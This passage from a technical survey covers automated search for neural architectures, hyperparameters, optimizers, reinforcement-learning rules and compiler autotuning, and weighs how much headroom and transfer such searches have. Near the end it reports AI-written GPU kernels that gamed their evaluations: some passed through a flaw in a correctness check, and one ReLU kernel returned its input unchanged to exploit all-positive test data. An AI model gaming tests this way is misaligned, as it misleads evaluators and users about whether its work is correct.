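Searches did best when the score included speed. A small NASNet classified 74.0% of ImageNet correctly, against 70.9% for the best comparable human design for phones. MnasNet, a 2018 Google system, scored networks partly on their running time, measured on a Pixel phone. It found a network 1.8 times as fast as the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and slightly more accurate. MobileNetV3, which combined search with changes by hand, became a common choice for phones. Networks of similar accuracy can differ greatly in speed, and the fastest one depends on the chip, so these searches had more room to improve than searches for accuracy alone.

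EfficientNet, from 2019, was probably the most widely used result of neural architecture search. A search produced a small network, and Tan and Le then enlarged it using a rule they had designed, which increases depth, width and image size together. The largest version reached about 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as an enlarged AmoebaNet, with 8.4 times fewer weights.

In two projects, researchers used automated search to try to improve the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that started from the original design. It matched a large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6% fewer weights. Google used it in Meena, a 2020 chatbot, but most developers of language models kept the standard design. Primer (2021) came from a search over a larger space of programs made of basic operations.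 Most of its benefit came from two simple changes, and its developers reported that it cut the compute needed for training fourfold for a model with 500 million weights. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models and Karpathy's *nanochat* use one of these changes, squaring the output of a standard activation function. Developers can adopt such a change with one line of code, while switching to a completely new architecture means redoing years of tuning.

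### Why the Transformer came from people

The Transformer appeared in 2017, also at Google, while the first large architecture searches were under way. Zoph and Le's search space for language had about 6 × 10¹⁶ recurrent cells. In all of them, each step combines the current word with a memory of the earlier ones, using addition or multiplication and one of four simple functions. None contains attention, which lets a model draw directly on any other word in the text. When Zoph and Le put their best cell into Google's translation system, they left the system's human-designed attention module in place and gained half a point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. The Transformer's designers kept attention and removed the recurrent cells, a change that a search over cells could not have made.

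The evaluator would not have helped much either. It measured perplexity on a small dataset, and all candidates had about the same number of weights. A large part of the Transformer's advantage came from processing all the words of a training text in parallel, which makes training on huge datasets practical. Zoph and Le's search did not reward this. A search space with attention and optional recurrence would have contained something like the Transformer, but nobody had built such a space, presumably because few people thought recurrence could be left out.

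### Searching the layers of language models

The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows only in proportion to length, but it can lose details. Nvidia's *Jet-Nemotron* (2025) starts with a trained Transformer and searches for the few layers that need standard attention. It replaces the others with linear attention and adjusts their dimensions to the hardware. *Jet-Nemotron* reports accuracy comparable to other small models and text generation up to 53.6 times as fast. In *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), the searched architecture with the best accuracy for its size beat all baselines of 500 million weights by at least 1.2 points on common-sense questions. *LLMForge* (2026) applies hardware-aware search to language models for edge devices such as phones.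 Like the earlier searches for phone networks, these mainly fit known kinds of layers to a machine.

Language models have also made it possible to search without a list of permitted parts. When the model writes architecture code directly, the reachable space is "essentially unbounded", according to *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026). The system in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts with no initial network to modify. The ceiling then depends on what the model tends to write. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models' proposals are often biased toward a narrow set of patterns from their training data. To account for this, the system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* uses its language model only until the proposed architectures stop improving, then runs a conventional search in a small space built around the result.

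### ASI-Arch and the straight line

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, made the boldest claim that architecture search need not saturate. Their system, ASI-Arch, uses language models to propose, program and analyze new forms of linear attention. In 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, it found 106 architectures that they call state of the art, later revised to 105. The cumulative number of these architectures rises linearly with computing time, which they called "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself".

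The line counts how many architectures beat an existing human design, not how good the best one is. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes the 105 as surpassing DeltaNet, the design from which the search started. If each candidate independently had the same 5.9% chance of beating DeltaNet, the count would on average rise in about the same straight line. If the system had become better at finding good architectures, the line should have bent upward. The straight line does show that the supply of designs better than DeltaNet had not run out. But if each candidate had needed to beat the best design so far, 1,773 equally promising candidates would have succeeded only about eight times on average.

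The best score followed a different pattern in two later runs, in which Liu, Nan and colleagues used a newer language model and produced 120 results each. In the first run, the best score was 2.35 out of 3 after 20 results, stayed there through 100, and reached 2.52 by 120. The other run ended at 2.43. A third of the score is a language model's assessment of the design, including how innovative it is.

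The search used models of 20 million weights, each trained on a billion tokens and tested on 500 questions per benchmark. Over the seven published benchmarks, that gives a sampling error of about 0.8 points, and dozens of the 105 architectures beat Gated DeltaNet, a stronger human design, by less than that. At 340 million weights, all the listed architectures beat it, by 0.27 to 2.48 points, but their order changes a good deal. The best architecture at 20 million weights led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size and by 1.28 at 340 million. The best at 340 million had led by only 0.43 at 20 million. The largest reduction in loss also shrinks at the larger size, from 0.26 to 0.08.

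Some of the improvement also requires more computing time and memory. At 1.3 billion weights, the five finalists train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use 42% to 99% more memory. They were trained on the same number of tokens as the baselines, so they had more computing time.

A faulty program can also let the model see the words it is supposed to predict. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) points out that this error improves the scores researchers use to choose between architectures. ASI-Arch checked its code for such leaks and discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline. It applied the strict test only at 340 million weights, so smaller leaks could have steered the search before then.

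No independent group appears to have repeated the search. *ASI-Evolve* comes from an overlapping team and reports the same 1,773 rounds. The most informative follow-up is a transfer test by Liu, Nan and colleagues, whose system summarized its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other architectures with 340 million weights. GLA, the weakest, improved by 2.05 points to 47.6, Mamba2 by 0.35 to 48.2 and HGRN2 by 0.14 to 47.8, so GLA mostly caught up with the other two. The researchers suggest that the other two were already close to saturation.

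### A team of agents on the same problem

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system on linear attention under stricter conditions. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took turns proposing changes to Gated DeltaNet-2, a human-designed architecture from 2026. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Every candidate got the same amount of computation, and its training steps could take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

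In 80 rounds at 150 million weights, the team's best design scored 1.04, where 0 is the baseline, and came in round 68. Without the profiles, the same model reached 0.54 in round 22 and never improved on it. Both versions could write any architecture that the rules allowed, so the way the proposer chose designs caused the early plateau, rather than the formal search space. Each version seems to have had only one run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

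The winner's advantage held in a much larger test, with 1.3 billion weights and 87 billion training tokens, where perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.05 to 15.74. The previous step by human designers, from Gated DeltaNet to its successor, had lowered it from 16.27 to 16.05. The gain in retrieving facts from a long text mostly disappeared outside the simplified test that guided the search. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 50.0% in that test, but in the full test it rose from 25.8% to 29.8% at the same model size and from 66.9% to 67.3% at 1.3 billion weights.

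*ArchSpace* (2026) offers a shared way to make such comparisons. It measures each architecture's loss at increasing budgets, then trains models with a billion weights on 150 billion tokens. Scaling laws fitted to its two baseline architectures predicted losses at up to ten times the fitted budgets with an average error of 0.32%, so a new design has a reliable standard to beat. Training settings tuned for one baseline also greatly improved the other without further tuning. As with cutout in 2017, a new architecture can look better than it is if the one it is compared with uses an older training recipe.

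## Headroom and transfer: AutoML and searched training algorithms

In architecture search, headroom was often small and several gains shrank in larger networks. Both effects can be given a number. Let Q(a) be the true quality of an algorithm a on some task, A the search space, and a₀ the algorithm in use now. The headroom is

$$H = \max_{a \in A} Q(a) - Q(a_0)$$

Nobody knows the maximum in a large space, so researchers estimate headroom from the best candidate anyone has found. Transfer is the share of a gain that survives when conditions change. If a search replaces a₀ with a₁, and Q′ measures quality on new data or at a larger scale, then

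$$T = \frac{Q'(a_1) - Q'(a_0)}{Q(a_1) - Q(a_0)}$$

A transfer of 1 means the whole gain survives, 0 means it disappears, and a negative value means the new algorithm does harm. For example, when ASI-Arch's best small architecture was scaled from 20 million to 340 million weights, its lead over Gated DeltaNet had a transfer of 0.31. Some of that loss may be due to the optimizer's curse.

### How a tuner chooses its trials

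Most AutoML systems work on tabular data, which has a row for each case, such as a patient, and a column for each property. Much of their job is tuning, the search for good hyperparameters. Bayesian optimization starts with a few random trials, then fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results. For any untried setting, the surrogate predicts a score μ and an uncertainty σ. The tuner runs the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f*, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the expected improvement is

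$$EI = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma}$$

where φ is the bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. A setting with a prediction of 90.2 ± 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.20 points. One with a prediction of 89.5 ± 1.5 has 0.38, so the tuner tries it first, even though it will probably do worse than the current best.

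Early stopping, as in ASHA, reduces the average compute per trial. A tuner might train 64 candidates for one hour each, continue the best 16 to four hours, the best four to 16 hours and the best one to 64 hours. This takes 208 hours, compared with 4,096 for training all of them fully. But it can discard candidates that start slowly and would have finished best. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of different training methods can cross several times late in training, so an early ranking may be wrong.

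### What tuning adds to good defaults

The headroom for tuning hyperparameters is the gap in performance between a software package's default setting and the best setting for a particular dataset. In *Tunability*, Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018) estimated this gap for six common algorithms on 38 binary classification datasets. They used 500,000 random trials for most of the algorithms, fitted a surrogate model for each dataset and searched it for the best setting. They also looked for a better default that does well on average across datasets.

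Probst and colleagues' main score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives it as a percentage, so 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. They chose each new default using nine tenths of the datasets and tested it on the rest.

| Algorithm | Gain from tuning over the package default | Part that a better default captures | Part left for tuning each dataset |
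|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear model) | 6.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Support vector machine | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbors | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, was for years the usual choice for tabular data. Better default settings capture 60% of its gain from tuning, and after that a user who tunes carefully can expect to gain less than two more points. These figures may be a little high, because they use the best of 100,000 predicted scores. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) covers 200 datasets and gives a similar ranking, with support vector machines and gradient boosting among the most tunable algorithms and random forests among the least.

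The new defaults were found by search, so their transfer can be calculated. The default for gradient boosting gained 2.9 points on the datasets used to choose it and 2.6 on held-out ones, a transfer of 0.9. For support vector machines, the gain fell from 1.4 points to 0.8. When Probst and colleagues scored by accuracy instead, the support vector machine gain fell from 1.1 points to −0.1. The best setting for a support vector machine varies widely between datasets, so a single default transfers poorly.

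### From AutoML systems to pretrained models

Auto-WEKA (2013) used Bayesian optimization to choose among 39 learning algorithms and their hyperparameters at once. Auto-sklearn (2015) added a search that started with settings that had worked on similar datasets, and it combined good models from the search into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. AutoGluon (2020) mostly skipped hyperparameter search and instead trained a fixed list of different models and stacked them in layers. It had the best average rank in *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of nine AutoML systems on 104 datasets, so the most successful system gained more from combining models than from searching for settings.

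Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark that can separate the effect of search from the effect of the model. They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51. They run most algorithms with default settings, with the best of 201 configurations (the default and 200 random ones), and with an ensemble of several configurations. Methods get Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest set at 1,000. A 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

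The following ratings come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which published its standings of 99 methods at the end of October 2026.

| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,138 | 1,173 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |
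| TabPFN-v2 (pretrained) | 1,246 | 1,272 | 1,326 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | – | – |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | – | – |

The pretrained models are also called tabular foundation models. One of them, TabPFN, is a Transformer trained once, mainly on artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. Given a table of labeled rows and the rows to predict, it returns predictions without further training. The best method without pretraining, a tuned and ensembled RealMLP, ranks 21st.

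For LightGBM, the full search adds 227 Elo points. Switching to an untuned Kumo-Tabular adds another 547. Elo reflects how often a method wins but not by how much, so TabArena also reports improvability. evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines this as the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best model on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Improvability therefore measures headroom relative to known models. It is 21.3% for the default LightGBM, 17.1% after tuning and ensembling, and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. Taken at face value, these averages imply that search lowered LightGBM's error by about 5% and that the change of model lowered it by a further 13%.

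A longer search does not seem to close the gap. In Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* figures for June 2026, AutoGluon scored 1,695 when given four hours and an untuned TabPFN-3 scored 1,673, a difference within the margin of error. Fitting took 289 seconds per thousand rows for AutoGluon and 5 for TabPFN-3. In September, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its new model beat a later version of AutoGluon by 130 points in a fifth of the time. AutoGluon had itself come to rely on pretrained models. Its ensemble included TabPFN-v2, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026).

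So the largest step came from a new kind of model designed by people. Training it still took a lot of computing, but the developers do this once and every later user benefits. Cheng, Gao and colleagues needed roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours to train TabAbax, which extends the earlier model TabICLv2. They took TabAbax's way of encoding numbers from two other recent models, and TabPFN-3.5 uses a similar encoding. This is reuse by people rather than by a search program.

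Not all of the progress transfers to harder data. TabAbax beats TabICLv2 by 115 rating points on TabArena but by 68 on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. On regression problems, its lead shrinks from 336 points to 127. The leads on BeyondArena are thus about 0.4 to 0.6 times those on TabArena, but this is only a rough measure of transfer because the two benchmarks rate different sets of competitors. BeyondArena includes tasks such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data, or for a later period. On these tasks, and on very large tables, Prior Labs still found tuned and ensembled neural networks ahead of TabPFN-3.5.

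### Searching for the rule that trains a network

In AutoML-Zero (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google searched over whole learning algorithms, including the method of training. Each candidate had three functions, which set up memory, made predictions and learned from examples. Each function was a list of basic mathematical operations. The search evolved candidates from empty programs, using about ten thousand parallel processes. It rediscovered linear models, then two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, and later refinements such as averaging the weights over time.

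The best program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for an ordinary two-layer network. It also beat the network by 3.0, 2.3 and 0.4 percentage points on three datasets not used in the search, so the gain transferred well at this small scale. But a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020, and most of what the search found had been known for years.

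Lion (2023), also from Google, came from a narrower search that started with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Leaving out a term that gradually shrinks the weights, the two rules are

$$\text{AdamW: } w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} \qquad \text{Lion: } w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta m_t + (1-\beta)g_t\big)$$

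where g is the current gradient, η the step size, β a mixing constant and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lion uses only the sign of its average, so every weight moves by the same amount, and it needs less memory because it does not store v. The search took about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. It tested candidates on small tasks, then put the most promising through larger ones to weed out those that worked only in miniature. Lion's developers reported up to two points more accuracy on ImageNet and up to 2.3 times less computation for training image generators, but on language models it was only similar to Adam or slightly better.

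VeLO (2022) replaced the formula with a small neural network that takes the gradients as input and outputs the weight changes. Its developers at Google trained this network on a wide range of tasks for about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly forty times the compute used in the Lion search, ignoring differences between chips. They reported that it beat Adam on all 83 tasks of their benchmark, even when Adam's step size was tuned, but did poorly on models with more than about 500 million weights. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO independently on a standard optimizer benchmark and found that it was no faster than its competitors and had a setting of its own that needed tuning for each problem.

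### Speed-ups under equal tuning

Wen and colleagues tested claims about optimizers for language models by comparing AdamW with ten alternatives, including Lion, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Many of the alternatives were claimed to give a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times. For models up to 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping changes that helped. They then extrapolated the best settings to models with 1.2 billion weights. They measured speed-up as the amount of training data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

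A poorly tuned AdamW baseline explained much of the claimed advantage. Earlier papers had often used the training settings from GPT-3, and raising the step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million weights. Copying AdamW's settings to other optimizers is also unfair, since Lion works best with about six times as much weight decay, the term that shrinks the weights. After equal tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion needed at most 5% more data than AdamW, but the gap widened as models grew.

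The fastest optimizers, such as Muon, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Their speed advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, a transfer of about 0.25. At that size, models trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. People designed nearly all of these optimizers, including Muon, so the shrinkage is not unique to automated search, but it would mislead any search that tests candidates on small models.

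The trend is not uniform. For a given model size, the advantage of several matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of training data. A similar comparison by Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to that comparison's smaller batches, the groups of examples processed in one step. They tested no models larger than 1.2 billion weights, and the trend might change above that size.

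### DiscoRL

The strongest evidence that a searched training algorithm can transfer comes from reinforcement learning, where the learner is called an agent. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an earlier search, which started from human-designed rules and took about three days and 20,000 to 50,000 mutations to find good ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 precursor of DiscoRL, describes a more ambitious search that determined both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

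DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, applies this idea on a much larger scale. The learning rule is a neural network, the meta-network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move toward. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning at the start, so the search can invent quantities that no human algorithm uses. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own game. If η stands for the weights of the meta-network, θ(η) for those of an agent after several updates under its rule, and J for the agent's reward, the search changes η in the direction

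$$\nabla_\eta J = \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J$$

The search works backward through the agent's learning to find which change in the learning rule would have led to more reward. Once the search ends, the rule stays fixed and trains new agents from scratch.

Oh and colleagues discovered Disco57 using 57 Atari games, then tested it without changes on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For Disco103, they added those games to the search and tested the result on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Lehman (2025), in a commentary for *Nature*, notes that the discovered rules beat several human-designed ones, including on some benchmarks the search had never used. The rules also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in the search, whereas the optimizers had lost most of their advantage at larger scales. Finding Disco103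 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, according to Gaspard (2026) in *GREMLIN*.

Two small independent tests had more mixed results. In Gaspard's test, Disco103 scored higher than DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm, on two of six games (Qbert and Seaquest) and lower on the other four. The conditions were far from those in which Disco103 was developed, because the agents were small networks that took the game's memory as input instead of its images, and they trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the *Nature* evaluation. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that Disco103 recovered faster than DQN when the controls of a simple game were suddenly reversed, but this advantage disappeared when both agents could store the same amount of past experience.

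Gaspard also ran a search of the same type with much less compute, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, the discovered rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-designed games, it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on the range of training games, though the short search may also have limited the rule. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex.

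That improvement came from putting more into the search. The discovered rule trains game-playing agents, and these results give no evidence that it makes the next rule easier to find. Lehman points out that people designed the space of possible rules, which was broad enough to include new ideas but smooth enough to search. The space leaves out radically different conceptions of reinforcement learning, and he expects adding them to take new human insights.

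## Gains that recur without compounding: compiler autotuning

A learning rule like Disco103 can train agents on any computer, but the fastest machine code for a calculation depends on the chip's cache size, memory speed and available instructions. Manufacturers release new chips every year or two, so people have to search for the fastest code again. Compiler autotuning therefore has a long record of repeated searches, which makes it a good place to check whether one search helps the next.

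### Timing the options

The simplest autotuners choose a few numbers, such as a tile size, by timing the code with different values. ATLAS, which Whaley and Dongarra developed in the late 1990s, is a library for matrix calculations that tunes itself during installation. It measures the cache, then times many versions of a small matrix multiplication with different tile sizes and instruction orders. Installation could take hours, but the result was often about as fast as the chip maker's hand-tuned library. Yotov and colleagues later calculated the settings from formulas based on the hardware and got code nearly as fast as ATLAS's, so much of the gain didn't require a search.

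FFTW, by Frigo and Johnson, dates from the same period and computes the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. A transform of length 1,024 can be split, for example, into stages of length 32 and 32, or 16 and 64. FFTW builds different splits from small prewritten routines, times them, and keeps the fastest. It can save the plan to a file, which its developers call "wisdom". Reusing the file saves time on the same machine, but the plan may be slow on a different one.

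### Searching over schedules

Halide, a 2012 language for image processing, enlarged the search space by separating what a program computes from how it computes it. The programmer writes the calculation once, and a separate schedule specifies the loop order, the tiling, which parts run in parallel, and whether to store intermediate results or recompute them. Every valid schedule gives the same answer, so a search can try different schedules without making the program incorrect.

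Timing one schedule takes about a second, and there can be billions to choose from. Later autotuners therefore learn a cost model, which predicts a program's speed as the surrogate in Bayesian optimization predicts a score. The search scores thousands of candidates with the model and times only the most promising. Halide's 2019 auto-scheduler builds a program one decision at a time and keeps the partial programs with the best predictions, although predictions for partial programs are unreliable. AutoTVM (2018), part of the TVM compiler, fills in the numbers in templates written by experts, and TVM needed more than 15,000 lines of these templates.

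*Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoided both limitations. It uses general rules to generate program outlines, fills in the details at random, and improves the complete programs through evolutionary search guided by a cost model. The table compares how much search each system needed to reach AutoTVM's final speed on an Intel processor.

| Neural network | Programs timed by AutoTVM | Programs timed by Ansor | AutoTVM's search time | Ansor's search time |
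|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 21,220 | 6,403 | 10.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| MobileNet-V2 (images) | 31,272 | 1,892 | 16.2 hours | 11 minutes |
| BERT (text) | 6,220 | 496 | 3.3 hours | 4 minutes |

With a longer search, networks tuned by Ansor ran up to 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative on the Intel processor, 2.6 times on an ARM processor and 1.7 times on an Nvidia GPU. Its advantage over chip makers' libraries was largest for unusual sizes, which are hard to tune by hand. The search typically leveled off within a thousand timings per operation. When Zheng and colleagues restricted Ansor to a search space like that of the templates, it ended with slower programs than all their other versions, so the new rules had raised the speed the search could reach.

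### Searching over instructions

A superoptimizer searches directly for the best sequence of machine instructions. Massalin's original version (1987) tried every sequence, starting with the shortest, until one gave the right answers. It found a four-instruction program for the sign function, which returns −1, 0 or 1, without the usual comparisons and jumps. But with 50 possible instructions, there are about 6 million sequences of length 4 and 2 × 10²⁰ of length 12, so this method works only for very short programs.

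STOKE (2013), from Stanford, searches for faster code by making random changes to an existing program. It scores each version by its errors on test cases and its estimated speed, and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. A solver then checks that the best version always gives the same results as the original. For a multiplication routine used in cryptography, STOKE found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler with strong optimization.

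Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning to write programs one instruction at a time, with rewards for correctness and speed. Its program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions instead of 18, and its program for sorting five used 42 instead of 46. The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines, which sped up sorting by up to 70% for very short lists but only about 1.7% for lists with more than 250,000 items.

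### What a recurring gain is

Let Q_d(a) be the speed of program a on chip d, and let a_c and a_d be the best programs found for an old chip c and a new chip d. The gap that the new chip opens is

$$G = \frac{Q_d(a_d)}{Q_d(a_c)}$$

A gain is recurring if G is above 1 for each new chip and knowing the old winner does little to shorten the search for the new one. Suppose G is 1.5 for each chip and each search takes ten hours. After five chips, the owner has spent fifty hours searching, and the program is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without the latest search. The five gains don't multiply to 7.6, because each replaces the last. The program may also run much faster because the chips have improved, but that speedup doesn't come from the search.

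Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. *KernelBenchX* (2026) compared kernels written by language models with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, on different GPUs. The typical kernel's speed relative to PyTorch differed 2.15-fold between its best and worst GPU. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. Some of this variation comes from PyTorch, which is better tuned for some chips than for others.

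Cost models carry over to new searches better than finished programs do. AutoTVM's developers found that measurements from earlier neural network layers made searches for new layers 2 to 10 times as fast. TenSet (2021), a collection of 52 million measurements from six hardware platforms, sped up searches by up to 10 times. Returns compound in the limited sense that earlier measurements speed up later searches, but this reuse doesn't improve the best program a search can find, and a search that already levels off within hours gains little from finishing sooner. Cost models can also become outdated. Halide's cost model had no training data for AVX-512, a set of wide instructions on newer Intel processors, so Zheng and colleagues had to turn those instructions off for part of their comparison. Ansor retrains its model from scratch as new timings come in, because training on fewer than 30,000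 programs is quick.

The most durable parts of these autotuners are the ones people wrote. Ansor's approach works on processors from Intel, ARM and Nvidia, and it needs only a mathematical definition to handle a new operation. Moving from AutoTVM to Ansor made every later search more productive, but neither system produced its successor.

### The floor under running time

Even a perfect search cannot make a program faster than the hardware allows. If a program moves B bytes to and from memory and performs N operations, on a chip with memory bandwidth β and arithmetic rate π, its running time t satisfies

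$$t \ge \max\left(\frac{B}{\beta},\ \frac{N}{\pi}\right)$$

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes the roofline model as a way to tell whether memory or arithmetic limits a kernel. An A100 GPU moves about 1.5 trillion bytes per second in practice and can do 156 trillion matrix operations per second in a common number format. Adding two of the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices from Leiserson's lecture means moving 201 million bytes, which takes at least 0.13 milliseconds, while the additions take almost no time. Multiplying them moves at least as much data, but the 137 billion operations take 0.88 milliseconds. Better use of memory can therefore speed up a slow addition kernel, but not a multiplication kernel that already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

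*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) gives an example with no room for a speedup. At the end of each training step, the optimizer reads every weight and its gradient and writes the new weight, moving 6 bytes per weight. For a model with 14.7 billion weights, that is 88 billion bytes, which take about 59 milliseconds to move at an A100's memory bandwidth. The existing program took 56 milliseconds, slightly less than this estimate because the bandwidth figure is approximate.

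The floor on running time applies only to one way of doing the calculation. FlashAttention, which people designed in 2022, made attention 2 to 4 times as fast by never writing a large intermediate table to main memory. A number format with fewer bytes or a new chip also lowers the floor. A tuner that varies only the schedule of a fixed calculation will not find any of these changes.

### Amdahl's law

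Speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part matters. Suppose it takes a share p of the running time T, and a search makes it σ times as fast. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the improved part takes pT/σ. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/\sigma}$$

This is Amdahl's law, from an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If a kernel takes 20% of the running time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the new time is 0.8 + 0.2/1.5 = 0.933 of the old, so the program is about 7% faster. A second 1.5-fold improvement to the same kernel adds 5% and a third adds 3.4%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the program only 1.25 times as fast. Equal gains on a kernel therefore produce saturating gains for the program, unless the search moves to other parts. Ansor does this by dividing a network into pieces,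 29 for ResNet-50, and working on the piece where improvement is estimated to reduce the total time most.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of the running time new kernels could plausibly improve. The share ranged from 8.9% for a language model with 70 billion weights to 58.2% for a recommendation system. They project that kernels written by language models would save 1.3% of the language model's running time and 8.6% of the recommendation system's. For the 1.3% figure, they appear to assume gains as large as those they measured on recommendation kernels. Using their results for general operations, the saving would be below 0.7%. They also treat the chip maker's matrix multiplication as already optimal, which may be slightly too pessimistic because AlphaEvolve found a faster matrix kernel for training Gemini on Google's chips.

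### Language models that write GPU kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels with language models, had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. Users soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was about three times slower than the original. A memory flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels bypass the correctness check, and Sakana withdrew the claims.

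*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and Arora, 2025) introduced 250 kernel-writing tasks the same month. The best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in May 2026, taking the fastest correct answer out of five. Kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But the standard test runs PyTorch without Tensor Cores, the GPU's special circuits for matrix multiplication, which users can turn on with one line of code. Some kernels also exploited the test data. One GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its input unchanged. It passed because all the test numbers were positive, and it scored a 374-fold speed-up.

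With Tensor Cores turned on and stricter tests, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's, although they were still faster on 53% of the tasks. The result also depends on the number format. In 16-bit BF16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on chains of several operations. Most of the real gains came from fusion, which combines operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

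GPT-5.6 did somewhat better against a stronger baseline. Agarwal and colleagues compared its kernels with both standard PyTorch and PyTorch's compiler. It wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single operations and beat the fastest baseline on 22 of them, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. They also ran a conventional search over 12 tile configurations for nine kernels from a smaller model. The search improved performance by 1.2% in total.

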